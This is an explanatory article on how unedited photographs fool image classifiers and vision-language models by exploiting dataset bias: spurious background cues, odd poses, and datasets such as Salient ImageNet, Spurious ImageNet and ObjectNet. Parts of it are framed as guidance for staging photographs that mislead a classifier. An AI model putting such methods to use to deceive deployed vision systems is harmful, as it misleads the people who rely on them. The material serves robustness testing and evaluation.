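# Real photographs of objects that mislead image classifiers by exploiting dataset bias

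## How an ordinary photograph can mislead a classifier

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image one label, such as "teapot" or "camel", from a fixed list and gives a confidence for each label on the list. Its developers train it on a large set of labelled photographs rather than on written descriptions of each object. They gradually adjust the model's internal numbers so that its labels match the given ones as often as possible. The model can therefore learn to use any visible pattern that helps predict the right label, whether that pattern is in the object or its surroundings.

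A classifier can mislabel an unedited photograph of an ordinary object that people would recognize at once. The object may be at an odd angle, in a room where such things aren't kept, or next to something that usually accompanies a different object. Which of these misleads the classifier depends on what the training photographs had in common.

### Where the training photographs come from

Most classifiers in this field were trained, or at least tested, on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was built. Its makers took the names of things from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of concepts, and searched for them on several image search engines. To get more pictures, they added words from the parent concept ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and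 translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then voted on whether each picture contained the object. By August 2014 the full collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts. "ImageNet" usually refers to the part chosen for a yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

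The labels are good, with five mistakes in the 1,500 test images that Russakovsky and colleagues checked by hand. But the workers voted only on whether the object was in the picture. They were told to accept objects that were partly hidden or in clutter, which adds some variety, but they could choose only from pictures that somebody had already thought worth putting online.

Leung, Ho and colleagues (2021) point out in *OOWL500* that people who put pictures online look for "good" images, and that what counts as good varies with the object. Pictures of trees show them from all sides and distances, while pictures of dogs tend to be close-ups of the face, and few show a dog from behind. ImageNet's teapot pictures are mostly side views that resemble product shots. *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (2018) gives a related explanation, that the usual viewpoint differs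 between classes and follows how adults tend to encounter the object in daily life.

Photographs in a dataset tend to show objects in typical places, just as they show them from typical angles. *PeRFception* (2022) notes that couches appear in living rooms and motorcycles on roads or in garages, and a classifier trained on such pictures may rely on the background. Certain objects also tend to appear together. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) discusses an ImageNet picture of a ski mask with the Alps behind it and no skis, which the model labeled "ski".

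### Dataset bias

Dataset bias is a regularity in a set of photographs that comes from how people collected them and does not hold in the world at large. In a classic demonstration, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), a simple classifier was trained on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets to tell which dataset an image came from. If all twelve were fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier should do little better than chance. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance. Some of that accuracy reflects the datasets' different aims, since one had more city streets and another more countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier still reached 61%, against 20% for chance. One dataset had unusually many side views, and ImageNet had unusually many racing cars.

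Torralba and Efros distinguish several sources of dataset bias, two of which matter most to a photographer. Selection bias comes from how pictures are chosen. A keyword search, for example, returns only particular types of image. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits, such as centering the object and photographing it in similar ways. In their example, almost all the mugs returned by an image search for "mug" had the handle on the right.

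They also measured how much worse a model does on pictures from other datasets. A model trained to find pictures of cars in one dataset scored 53.4% on average when the test pictures came from the same dataset, and 27.5% when they came from the others. (The score is average precision, which is high when the model ranks the pictures with cars above those without.) These were small models from before deep learning, each trained with 500 car pictures, so the exact size of the drop is a poor guide to later models.

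Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of naming the collection an image came from, using three very large web collections and a modern neural network. The network identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for chance. That looks like worse bias than in 2011, but Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this reading. The collections differ in the typical size of their images, and resizing an image to a standard size leaves faint traces. When they fed meaningless computer-made textures of 100 by 100 pixels to three networks trained for the game, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of every 1,000 to the collection in which small images are common. When they grouped the real images by content, without telling the algorithm which collection each came from, the groups matched the collections only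 46.95% of the time.

That last figure probably understates the difference in content, because grouping without labels follows whatever divides the images most strongly, which may not be their origin. A simple classifier trained on the same features reached 66.91%. A photographer cannot exploit traces left by resizing, but can exploit bias in an object's pose, its setting and what appears with it. The skewed viewpoints and the drop in accuracy on other people's pictures are better evidence of that bias than the guessing game.

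### Spurious cues and shortcuts

A spurious cue is a visible feature that accompanies a class in the training photographs but is not part of the object. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car on a highway, where the body of the car is a robust cue and the highway is a spurious one, however often the two occur together. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) defines a correlation as spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture and 90% of those from another do, the link between cows and green is strong, but it varies by place, which shows that it is spurious.

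Some classifiers rely on an object's surroundings to identify it. *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (2023) reports a model that relied on the tennis court instead of the racquet, and on the railway tracks instead of the train, sometimes when no train was in view. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows a small dog that a model labelled as a big dog, apparently because the dog was outdoors.

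*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the general phenomenon its usual name. Shortcut learning happens when a model learns a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In the paper's smallest example, a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes around, because it had learned to classify them by position. Rules based on shape, which is what people have in mind, or on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, would have fitted the training pictures equally well. Testing on similar pictures can't show which of the three rules a network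 has learned, because all three give the same answers.

Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which networks failed to recognise cows photographed on a beach, and another case in which a network labelled a green hillside without any animals as a "herd of grazing sheep". People also use context, and recognise things faster where they expect them, but their recognition suffers much less when the context is missing. A photograph can therefore mislead a classifier even when people recognise the object in it correctly.

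### Cows, camels and the arithmetic of two cues

In a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, most cow pictures show green pasture and most camel pictures show desert. A network trained on these pictures then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. To make the mechanism exact, we can use fictitious numbers and assume that once we know which animal is in the picture, the background tells us nothing more about how clear its shape will be.

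Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, that 95% of cow photographs show grass and 5% sand, and that the reverse holds for camels. Grass is then 19 times as likely with a cow as with a camel (95 divided by 5), and sand is 19 times as likely with a camel. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence, multiplies the ratios:

odds of cow against camel = prior odds × ratio from the shape × ratio from the background

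Suppose cow and camel are equally likely beforehand, and the visible shape favours cow by 4 to 1, which is modest evidence. Grass favours cow by 19 to 1, so for a cow on grass the odds are 4 × 19, or 76 to 1, and the classifier is about 99% confident that it is a cow. Sand favours camel by 19 to 1, so for the same cow on sand the odds of cow are 4 to 19. The classifier's confidence in "cow" drops to about 17%, and it answers "camel". A viewer who gives the sand the same weight but has far better evidence from the shape, say 1,000 to 1, still ends at about 53 to 1, or 98% for cow.

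| Evidence from the shape | Cow on grass | Cow on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, 4 to 1 | 76 to 1 (about 99%) | 4 to 19 (about 17%) |
| Strong, 1,000 to 1 | 19,000 to 1 (over 99.9%) | about 53 to 1 (about 98%) |

The classifier is right in three of the four cells and wrong only when a weak view is combined with sand. In this example, the sand exactly cancels the evidence from the animal's shape when the shape ratio is 19 to 1. Someone staging a misleading photograph therefore wants the ratio to be below 19 to 1 for the classifier but far above it for a person. An odd angle can weaken the shape evidence for the classifier but not for a person if the training data contained few such angles, and the unusual setting then reverses the classifier's answer.

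The example also shows why ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose the classifier reads the shape correctly for 80% of cows and 80% of camels, which is one way to get a ratio of 4 to 1. The background's ratio of 19 to 1 always outweighs it, so the classifier labels every picture with grass "cow" and every picture with sand "camel". It scores 95% on test photographs from the same source, where a classifier that used only shape would score 80% and appear worse. If the backgrounds are instead chosen by coin toss, the first classifier's score falls to 50%, and if every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, it falls to zero. The shape-only classifier still scores 80% in both cases.

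ImageNet's own test has this weakness, because its makers gathered the test images in the same way as the training images. Arjovsky and colleagues note more generally that researchers routinely shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets, which makes the two sets alike and removes the information about which patterns would still hold in a different place. Mucsányi and colleagues describe top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct) as rising from 2013 to 2020 and then levelling off, as if the task were nearly done. But a model can reach high accuracy on this test while relying heavily on the background.

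Real networks don't necessarily multiply ratios as Bayes' rule does, and real cues are seldom independent. A tan cow on tan sand, for instance, has a fainter outline than the same cow on grass, so an unusual background may also make the animal harder to see. Training may also make the problem worse than the example suggests. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cow and camel story into an artificial test problem in which the signal from the animal has a hundredth of the scale of the signal from the background. The animal is still the reliable cue, but the background is far easier to learn, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites findings that networks tend to learn easy features over the ones that make up the object. Once the background alone gives the right answer in 95% of cases, few errors remain to make the model learn shape better.

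### Staged photographs and how to get them

A natural adversarial example is an unmodified real photograph that people label correctly but a classifier does not. *One-Pixel Shortcut* takes such photographs as a sign that networks rely on background or texture. This explanation is plausible for many of the photographs, but a single wrong label is not enough to tell which cue caused the error.

A staged photograph is also unedited, but someone chose the object's pose, place or surroundings, or the position of the camera. In an image with computed pixel changes, an algorithm altered a finished picture until the classifier's label changed. A staged photograph needs only ordinary things, whereas a printed adversarial patch, though also placed in front of the camera, carries a pattern that an algorithm designed to mislead a model.

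There are four ways to get a misleading photograph without editing. The first is to randomize the conditions, as *ObjectNet* did with background, rotation and viewpoint, so that none of them predicts the label and a model that relies on them no longer benefits. The second is to turn the object or move the camera until the classifier fails. The third is to change only the object's surroundings, by removing what usually accompanies it or adding what usually accompanies something else. The fourth is to select existing photographs that a classifier gets wrong, which is how the test set ImageNet-A was made.

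## Finding the misleading cues a classifier has learned

Someone who wants to stage a misleading photograph first has to find out which cues the classifier relies on. In the best-known example, many of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures show the bird at a feeder, and some classifiers label a photograph of a feeder "hummingbird" even when there is no bird in it. There are several ways to find such a cue, and those that take less work give weaker evidence that the classifier relies on it.

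### Training photographs, heatmaps and hidden regions

The easiest check is to look through a class's training photographs, of which there are about 1,300 per class in ImageNet. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found a feeder in 15% of the hummingbird pictures and part of one in another 15%. Few people would overlook a cue this common. But this check doesn't show whether the classifier uses what appears alongside the object. Sky appears behind many kinds of bird, for example, so it does little to distinguish them. People can also miss a cue they didn't think to look for. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, make this objection to methods that start from a list of suspected cues.

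A heatmap colours the parts of a picture to which the model, or one of its internal features, responds most. It works well when the coloured area contains only one thing. Singla and Feizi show one heatmap that clearly picks out the ground rather than the water or sky, and another that covers both a cougar and some wires. To find out which of these the model was responding to, they altered the second picture to strengthen the response, and the wires became more prominent.

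Heatmaps are less useful to someone who doesn't already suspect a particular cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in partly artificial datasets so that they knew what each model relied on. They then tested three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps. None was effective when the user did not know the cue beforehand, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also gave false alarms for models that relied on no planted cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. In either case, a tester can use a heatmap to get ideas but needs another test to confirm them.

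Hiding part of the picture is a more direct test. If the classifier gives the same label with the object covered, the surroundings may have been enough to produce it. However, Singla and Feizi point out that ordinary classifiers are not trained on pictures with blacked-out regions, so the label may change just because the picture is unusual. Neuhaus and colleagues add that a mask cut to the object's outline still reveals its shape, while a rectangular mask hides much of the scene.

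In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) show how large these side effects can be. They deleted the parts of the input that covered an object, then asked vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, whether the object was there. One model, Qwen2-VL, wrongly answered yes for 50.2% of pictures with strong cues and 37.2% of pictures with weak ones, which suggests that the cues matter. But the same model wrongly answered yes for less than 2% of ordinary pictures that had neither the object nor the cue, so most of the 37.2% probably comes from the deletion itself. A photographer can avoid this problem by removing the object and photographing the scene without it.

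### Core and spurious features in Salient ImageNet

Examining the features a model computes can reveal cues that nobody suspected. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, reduces a picture to 2,048 numbers called features just before it assigns labels. Other networks work similarly. The score for each class is the sum of these features, weighted specifically for that class, plus a constant. Features with a large weighted value therefore contribute most to the label.

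Singla and Feizi took the five features that contributed most, on average, to each of 232 ImageNet classes, and asked paid workers what each feature responded to. The workers saw the five pictures with the highest value for the feature, heatmaps, and altered versions of the pictures that exaggerated whatever raised the value. They labeled a feature core if it responded to something that is always part of the object, and spurious if it responded to a separate object or the background. Each label was decided by a majority of five workers. The workers labeled 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious.

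The judgements carried over to other pictures. For each feature, Singla and Feizi collected the class's 65 training pictures with the highest values for it and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. In 95% of cases, a majority thought the heatmaps marked the same thing in both groups. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 pictures with their core or spurious regions marked.

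Singla and Feizi then added mild noise to one kind of region at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the unaltered pictures in the class "drake" (a male duck). Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when the noise covered a spurious region such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when it covered a core region such as the bird's head. Across all the classes, noise in spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much as noise in core regions for each of the four models they tested.

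Neuhaus and colleagues object that the noise test does not show which cues are harmful. A harmful spurious cue makes the classifier name the class even when the object is absent. Because the duck is still in the picture when noise covers the water, the test shows that the water helps the classifier recognise a duck, but not that the classifier would label an empty pond "drake".

### Splitting the class score into components

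Neuhaus and colleagues also start from the last-layer features, but they look for combinations of features rather than single ones. Their method is called class-wise neural principal component analysis. For one class, let φ(x) be the list of features for picture x, and w the list of weights for that class. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives the weighted features:

ψ(x) = w ⊙ φ(x)

The class score is the sum of the entries of ψ(x) plus a constant b. The next step is to calculate m, the average of ψ(x) over the training pictures of the class, and see how individual pictures differ from it. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data varies most, each at right angles to the others. If a feeder appears in only some hummingbird pictures, one of these directions may separate them from the rest.

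Each direction v, or component, contributes a definite amount to the score:

contribution of v = (sum of the entries of v) × (v · (ψ(x) − m))

The second factor measures how far the picture lies from the average along v, and the first converts that distance into points of class score. Because the directions together account for every difference from the average, the contributions add up exactly:

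class score = average score of the class + sum of all contributions

A fictitious example with only two features shows how this works. Suppose that one feature responds to red petals and the other to glass bottles, and that their average weighted values in the hummingbird pictures are 3 and 1. A picture of a feeder has the values 3.6 and 1.8, so it differs from the average by 0.6 and 0.8. If one component is v = (0.6, 0.8), the distance along it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 1. The entries of v add up to 1.4, so this component contributes 1.4 points. The other component, (0.8, −0.6), contributes nothing. The score is 1.4 points above the class average, and all of it comes from the combination of red petals and glass, which neither feature represents alone. (The same split allows a correction called SpuFix, which removes the positive contribution of a bad component.)

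The calculation doesn't show what a component stands for, so Neuhaus and colleagues visualise it by starting with a plain grey image and adjusting its pixels, within a fixed limit, to make the component's contribution as large as possible. With an ordinary classifier, the result would be meaningless noise, because tiny changes that people cannot interpret are enough to raise its scores. An adversarially robust model is trained to resist such changes, so raising its score takes visible structure. When they used a robust ResNet-50 to visualise the feeder component of "hummingbird", the image showed a recognisable feeder and no bird.

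A person can't inspect 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore made pictures for only the 128 components that varied most within each class, and kept the ten whose pictures the model assigned to the class with the highest confidence. This confidence is informative because they adjusted the pixels only to raise one component's contribution. If the model is confident that a picture of a feeder shows a hummingbird, the feeder is probably a harmful cue.

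A researcher then judged each of the ten components by looking at its generated picture, the five training pictures with the largest contributions, and their heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, all five training pictures contained it, and the heatmaps lay mostly outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and 322 of them, in 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them.

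Neuhaus and colleagues report that the Salient ImageNet method found more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes, but with a weaker standard of proof. To compare the methods, they applied theirs to the robust network that Singla and Feizi had used. The top five single features for "hummingbird" picked out similar pictures and missed the feeder. For "badger", three of the five features had the same top five pictures. Their method's components overlap less because they are orthogonal, so someone who inspects only a few is more likely to find a rare cue.

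### Photographing the cue without the object

To confirm that a cue is harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. They sorted the nine million pictures in the public OpenImages collection by the contribution of the spurious component. They then took the top 625 pictures that the robust model assigned to the class, and kept those that did not show the object but that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the class. In the cases they describe, this left between 77 pictures (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car", where the cue is graffiti). OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so many of the hummingbird pictures showed red flowers, and they searched the photo site Flickr for more feeders.

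These photographs show two kinds of failure:

- **The class spreads to the cue.** The classifier labels a feeder "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala", although none of these objects is present. Neuhaus and colleagues call this a spurious class extension. Ordinary testing does not reveal it, because the test pictures of hummingbirds all contain hummingbirds.
- **The cue overrides another object.** Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training pictures, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat". This is a spurious shared feature.

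Both can happen with the same cue. Two of the photographs show bees on a feeder, and all four classifiers labelled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is also on the usual list of 1,000 classes. Pictures like these are a fairer test than pictures of an empty feeder, which a classifier limited to that list cannot label correctly because the list has no entry for a bird feeder. When a bee is on the feeder, people can see that "bee" is a correct label.

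Neuhaus and colleagues kept only pictures that fooled the classifiers, so their photographs show that the failure exists but not how common it is. In a small check without this filter, they collected ten pictures each of feeders, buildings along canals and American flags. Their robust model labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". These figures are rough, because they come from only ten pictures per cue and one rather weak model, but they suggest that such failures are common for strong cues.

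### Results on Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues used this test to build a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to give it the wrong label. In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured how often four models gave the wrong label for six of the cues. ViT-B, in the last column, is a vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet-50.

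| Cue and wrong label | ResNet-50, older training | ResNet-50, newer training | Robust ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder or red flowers, "hummingbird" | 60% | 37% | 93% | 33% |
| Graffiti, "freight car" | 73% | 89% | 99% | 83% |
| Water jet, "fireboat" | 67% | 68% | 64% | 45% |
| Houses by a river, "gondola" | 49% | 73% | 99% | 51% |
| American flag, "flagpole" | 95% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
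| Plants or trees, "koala" | 48% | 51% | 48% | 39% |

A flag misled every model almost every time, but a feeder or red flower misled the vision transformer in only a third of the pictures. The way the pictures were selected makes these shares higher than they would be for photographs taken at random. When MaungMaung and colleagues changed the colour of a red flower that a model had labelled "hummingbird", the label changed too, so a photographer should try several versions of a cue before giving up on it.

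Neuhaus and colleagues instead score models by how well their confidence separates pictures of the class from pictures that show only the cue. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a random picture of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" confidence than a random picture of a feeder. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the 100 cues for some of the models they tested, all from 2022 or earlier.

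| Model | Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 1,000 classes | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | 1,000 classes | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | 1,000 classes | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Full ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-L (CLIP) | Two billion captioned images, then 1,000 classes | 88.2% | 0.912 |
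| ViT-B | Full ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 86.0% | 0.917 |

The robust network of Singla and Feizi, which was not used to choose the pictures, also scored only 0.651, so the robust model's low score is not just a result of using that model to choose them. Training on the full ImageNet collection usually helped. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes in that collection, so training on it rewards a model for distinguishing the cue from the object.

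A classifier can have a high AUC and still make many errors. If it is 99% confident that real quills are quills and 60% confident that pages of handwriting are, its AUC is perfect, but it labels every page "quill". A ConvNeXt-L with an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" gave that label to more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting. Someone who builds misleading photographs should therefore count wrong labels as well as measure AUC.

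### Texture and local shape

Misleading cues can also lie on the object itself. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues claimed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely too much on texture. (Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, build up their answer from small patches of the picture.) They used an algorithm to make pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of clocks. People tended to identify the pictures by shape, while the networks tended to use texture.

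*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes this conclusion. The added texture also carried colour and pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object, so the networks had more texture to use. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 pictures in 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as the parts of an object. To remove texture, they smoothed the surfaces while keeping the edges. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture and 83% without the overall shape, but only 28% without local shape. Without local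 shape, a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% and the twenty human participants kept 76%.

However, the tests were not equally severe. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Their result therefore weakens the claim that texture dominates, but does not show that texture matters little. Either way, older networks depend on local detail more than people do, so an odd angle may mislead them by hiding an object's typical parts.

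### Automatic discovery in newer models

Vision-language models often have no fixed list of classes, so a tester can't always split a class score into components. Hosseini and colleagues' method, SpurLens, needs only the model's answers. The language model GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that commonly appear with an object. For each thing, an object detector ranks a large set of real photographs by how clearly it is visible. The tester then shows the model the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and asks whether the object is there, using three versions of the question. The strongest cue is the one with the largest difference in "yes" answers between the two ends.

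Hosseini and colleagues run the test on photographs with the object, to see whether the model misses it when the cue is absent, and on photographs without the object, to see whether the cue alone makes the model answer "yes". For LLaVA, the strongest cue for "bird" was again a feeder. Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes, but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse.

Hosseini and colleagues found both kinds of error in all five models they tested. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, recognition was 10.5 to 20.4 percentage points lower without the strongest cue. On ImageNet photographs without the object, the models wrongly answered yes in 0.2% to 1.9% of cases when the cue was absent and in 5.2% to 18.8% when it was present. The newest model, Qwen3.5 from February 2026, had the highest rate of wrong yes answers when the cue was present. But all five models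 are small, and they warn that their figures can't be used to rank models.

Two features of the method probably make the effect look larger than it is. Picking the largest of up to 32 differences favours cues that scored high partly by luck, although Hosseini and colleagues report that the differences exceed those of a random baseline. Photographs without the cue may also differ in other ways, such as showing the object smaller or partly hidden. A tester can check for this by photographing the same object with and without the cue.

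At least some of the bias in these models comes from the vision side rather than the language side. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, the part that processes the picture, and found an average gap of about 6 percentage points, similar to Qwen2-VL's.

Image search can also reveal cues. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to rank a set of pictures by how well they match a word. Another model captions all the pictures, and the method compares how often each thing appears in the captions of the top-ranked pictures and in those of the whole set. In a search of faces for "good", smiling faces were overrepresented among the top results. Nobody has to guess the cues beforehand, but a cue that affects a ranking may not be strong enough to change a label.

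Parent and colleagues prove that an imperfect captioning model does not reverse the direction of a bias, as long as it mentions a thing more often when the thing is present than when it is absent. The proof assumes that the captioning model's error rates are the same for top-ranked pictures as for the rest. This assumption may fail if the captioning model has learned the same association as the model under test. For example, a captioning model that tends to mention a feeder whenever it detects a hummingbird could report a link that the pictures do not contain.

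When a model's internals are accessible, Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for cues in the connections between its internal features. They flag a feature as spurious if it strongly influences the class but rarely occurs with the object in pictures from three datasets. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, their method again found bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car". They show only these two classes, and a person still has to look at pictures to work out what each feature means.

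## Photographing objects in randomly assigned poses and places

The methods in the previous section find misleading cues one at a time, and a person usually has to recognise what each cue is. Random assignment makes this unnecessary. If the experimenter randomly chooses the room, the object's pose and the camera angle for every photograph, a classifier gains nothing from relying on any of them, even if nobody knew that it did. Properties assigned this way are called controls.

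The leading example is ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs that researchers from MIT and IBM published in 2019. They paid people to photograph household objects at home, and an app assigned the room, the object's pose and the camera angle.

In the example of cows and camels, grass favoured "cow" by 19 to 1. In ObjectNet, a teapot and a hammer each have a one in four chance of being photographed in the kitchen, so the kitchen favours neither. A classifier trained on web photographs may still treat a kitchen as evidence for a teapot, which makes it more likely to mislabel a hammer photographed there.

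Random assignment doesn't make every photograph misleading. About a quarter of the teapots are still photographed in the kitchen, and some of those stand upright. A classifier's score is therefore an average over easy and hard conditions. This is useful for judging the classifier, but someone who only wants pictures that fool it will also get many that don't.

### Instructions on the phone

The app randomly chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations and one of three camera positions (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees), giving 600 possible combinations. Classes averaged about 160 photographs, so a typical class could cover little more than a quarter of the combinations.

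The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, like those who labelled ImageNet. In the task *ObjectNet* describes, each worker scanned a QR code to continue on a phone, then chose an object from ten short descriptions or asked for ten others. The app showed a box representing the object, with two faces labelled, such as the front and top of a chair. The box turned from an everyday pose to the assigned one, and a second animation showed where to hold the camera.

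The worker then took the object to the assigned room and posed it by holding it or propping it up. People could not reliably remember the rotation, so the box stayed on the camera screen in its final position, and the worker lined the object up with the box before taking the picture. Finally, the worker confirmed that the picture showed the right kind of object and was not too blurry.

Workers never saw an example photograph, because it would have led them to pick objects that looked like the example, making the collection less varied. Without an example, they posed objects less exactly, coming within about 20 degrees of the assigned rotation, depending on the axis. In about a third of the tasks, the app also showed a computer model of a car in the right rotation. This could not bias the choice of object because ObjectNet has no cars. Workers got rough sketches only for forks and spoons,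 because people disagreed about which side was the front.

The box introduces a slight bias because it suits objects with a clear front and roughly the same proportions as the box. Using a cube for every object would have avoided favouring certain proportions, but it confused the workers.

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, where ObjectNet was published, suggested getting more accurate poses with phone software such as ARKit or ARCore, which tracks positions in space. Computer-generated scenes would allow even closer control, but ObjectNet's makers argued in their reply to the reviewers that such scenes are too easy because rendered objects stand out from the background. They added that a few digital models of a chair can't match the variety of real chairs.

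### Which objects, and how many of each

The makers began with a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 that were hard to move (beds), were unsafe to handle (fire alarms), raised privacy concerns, or were understood differently by different people (armbands). They dropped another 52, such as golf clubs, because too few workers had one. This left 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet.

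The app offered workers rare objects more often than common ones, because workers choosing freely would have sent many photographs of the most common objects and few of the rest. The classes ended up fairly even in size, averaging about 160 photographs with a standard deviation of 44. Without this correction, a few common objects would have dominated the overall accuracy, which is an average over all the photographs.

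### Rejected photographs and the cost

According to *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, developing the idea and the app took three years. Collecting the photographs took another year. 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the dataset's creators checked each one by hand and kept 50,000.

The most common fault was photographing a screen, which accounted for 23% of the collection. Workers who did not have the object had photographed a picture of it instead. Classifiers recognised these pictures very easily, presumably because they resembled the web photographs used in training, so the makers removed them. Photographs from offices where many Mechanical Turk workers sit together made up 20% and would have repeated the same background. In 10%, the room was wrong or the picture showed a face or other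 private information. These shares add up to more than the 48% removed because some photographs had several faults. MIT CSAIL adds that some workers tried to help by labelling the objects or placing them on a white background.

The people who checked the photographs had instructions to reject only clear violations. If they had rejected every object they could not identify, only objects that people recognize easily would have remained. The dataset's makers found that most of the workers who took the photographs did either nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, so a puzzling picture from a reliable worker probably does show the right object.

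The makers estimate that each photograph took about 1.5 minutes and that workers earned about 10 dollars an hour. This gives the total for everything the workers sent in:

95,824 × 1.5 minutes ≈ 2,400 hours, or about 24,000 dollars

That is 25 cents per photograph taken and 48 cents per photograph kept. At the same rates, 1,000 usable photographs would take about 1,900 attempts and cost about 480 dollars. These figures assume that workers were also paid for rejected photographs. They exclude Mechanical Turk's fees, checking, and the design of the app, which probably cost far more than the photographs.

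### Keeping the photographs out of training

ObjectNet has no training set, so models tested on it must be trained on other pictures. They therefore cannot use regularities that training and test photographs from one collection share, including ones that people don't notice. The licence, as reproduced on the model and dataset sharing site Hugging Face, allows research and commercial use but forbids using the photographs to tune any model.

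A licence does not stop someone from accidentally collecting the photographs along with millions of others from the web. ObjectNet's makers mention a widely used set of bird photographs that turned out to overlap with ImageNet, which cast doubt on some published results. They therefore put a one-pixel red border around every photograph. Anyone who posts a photograph online must keep the border, so that people who find it in a training set can see where it came from. Testers remove the border just before giving the photograph to a model.

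The border makes a leak easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. Cropping the picture removes the border, and shrinking a large photograph may blur the one-pixel line until it is hard to see. Anyone building a new test set can easily add the same border, but should also keep some photographs offline.

### The drop in accuracy in 2019

The makers tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 shared classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of the same classes. The drop was about the same for top-1 and top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's first five. *ObjectNet* gives the drop as "40-45%", which could also mean a relative loss, but MIT CSAIL reports it in percentage points, from a high of 97% on ImageNet to 50–55%.

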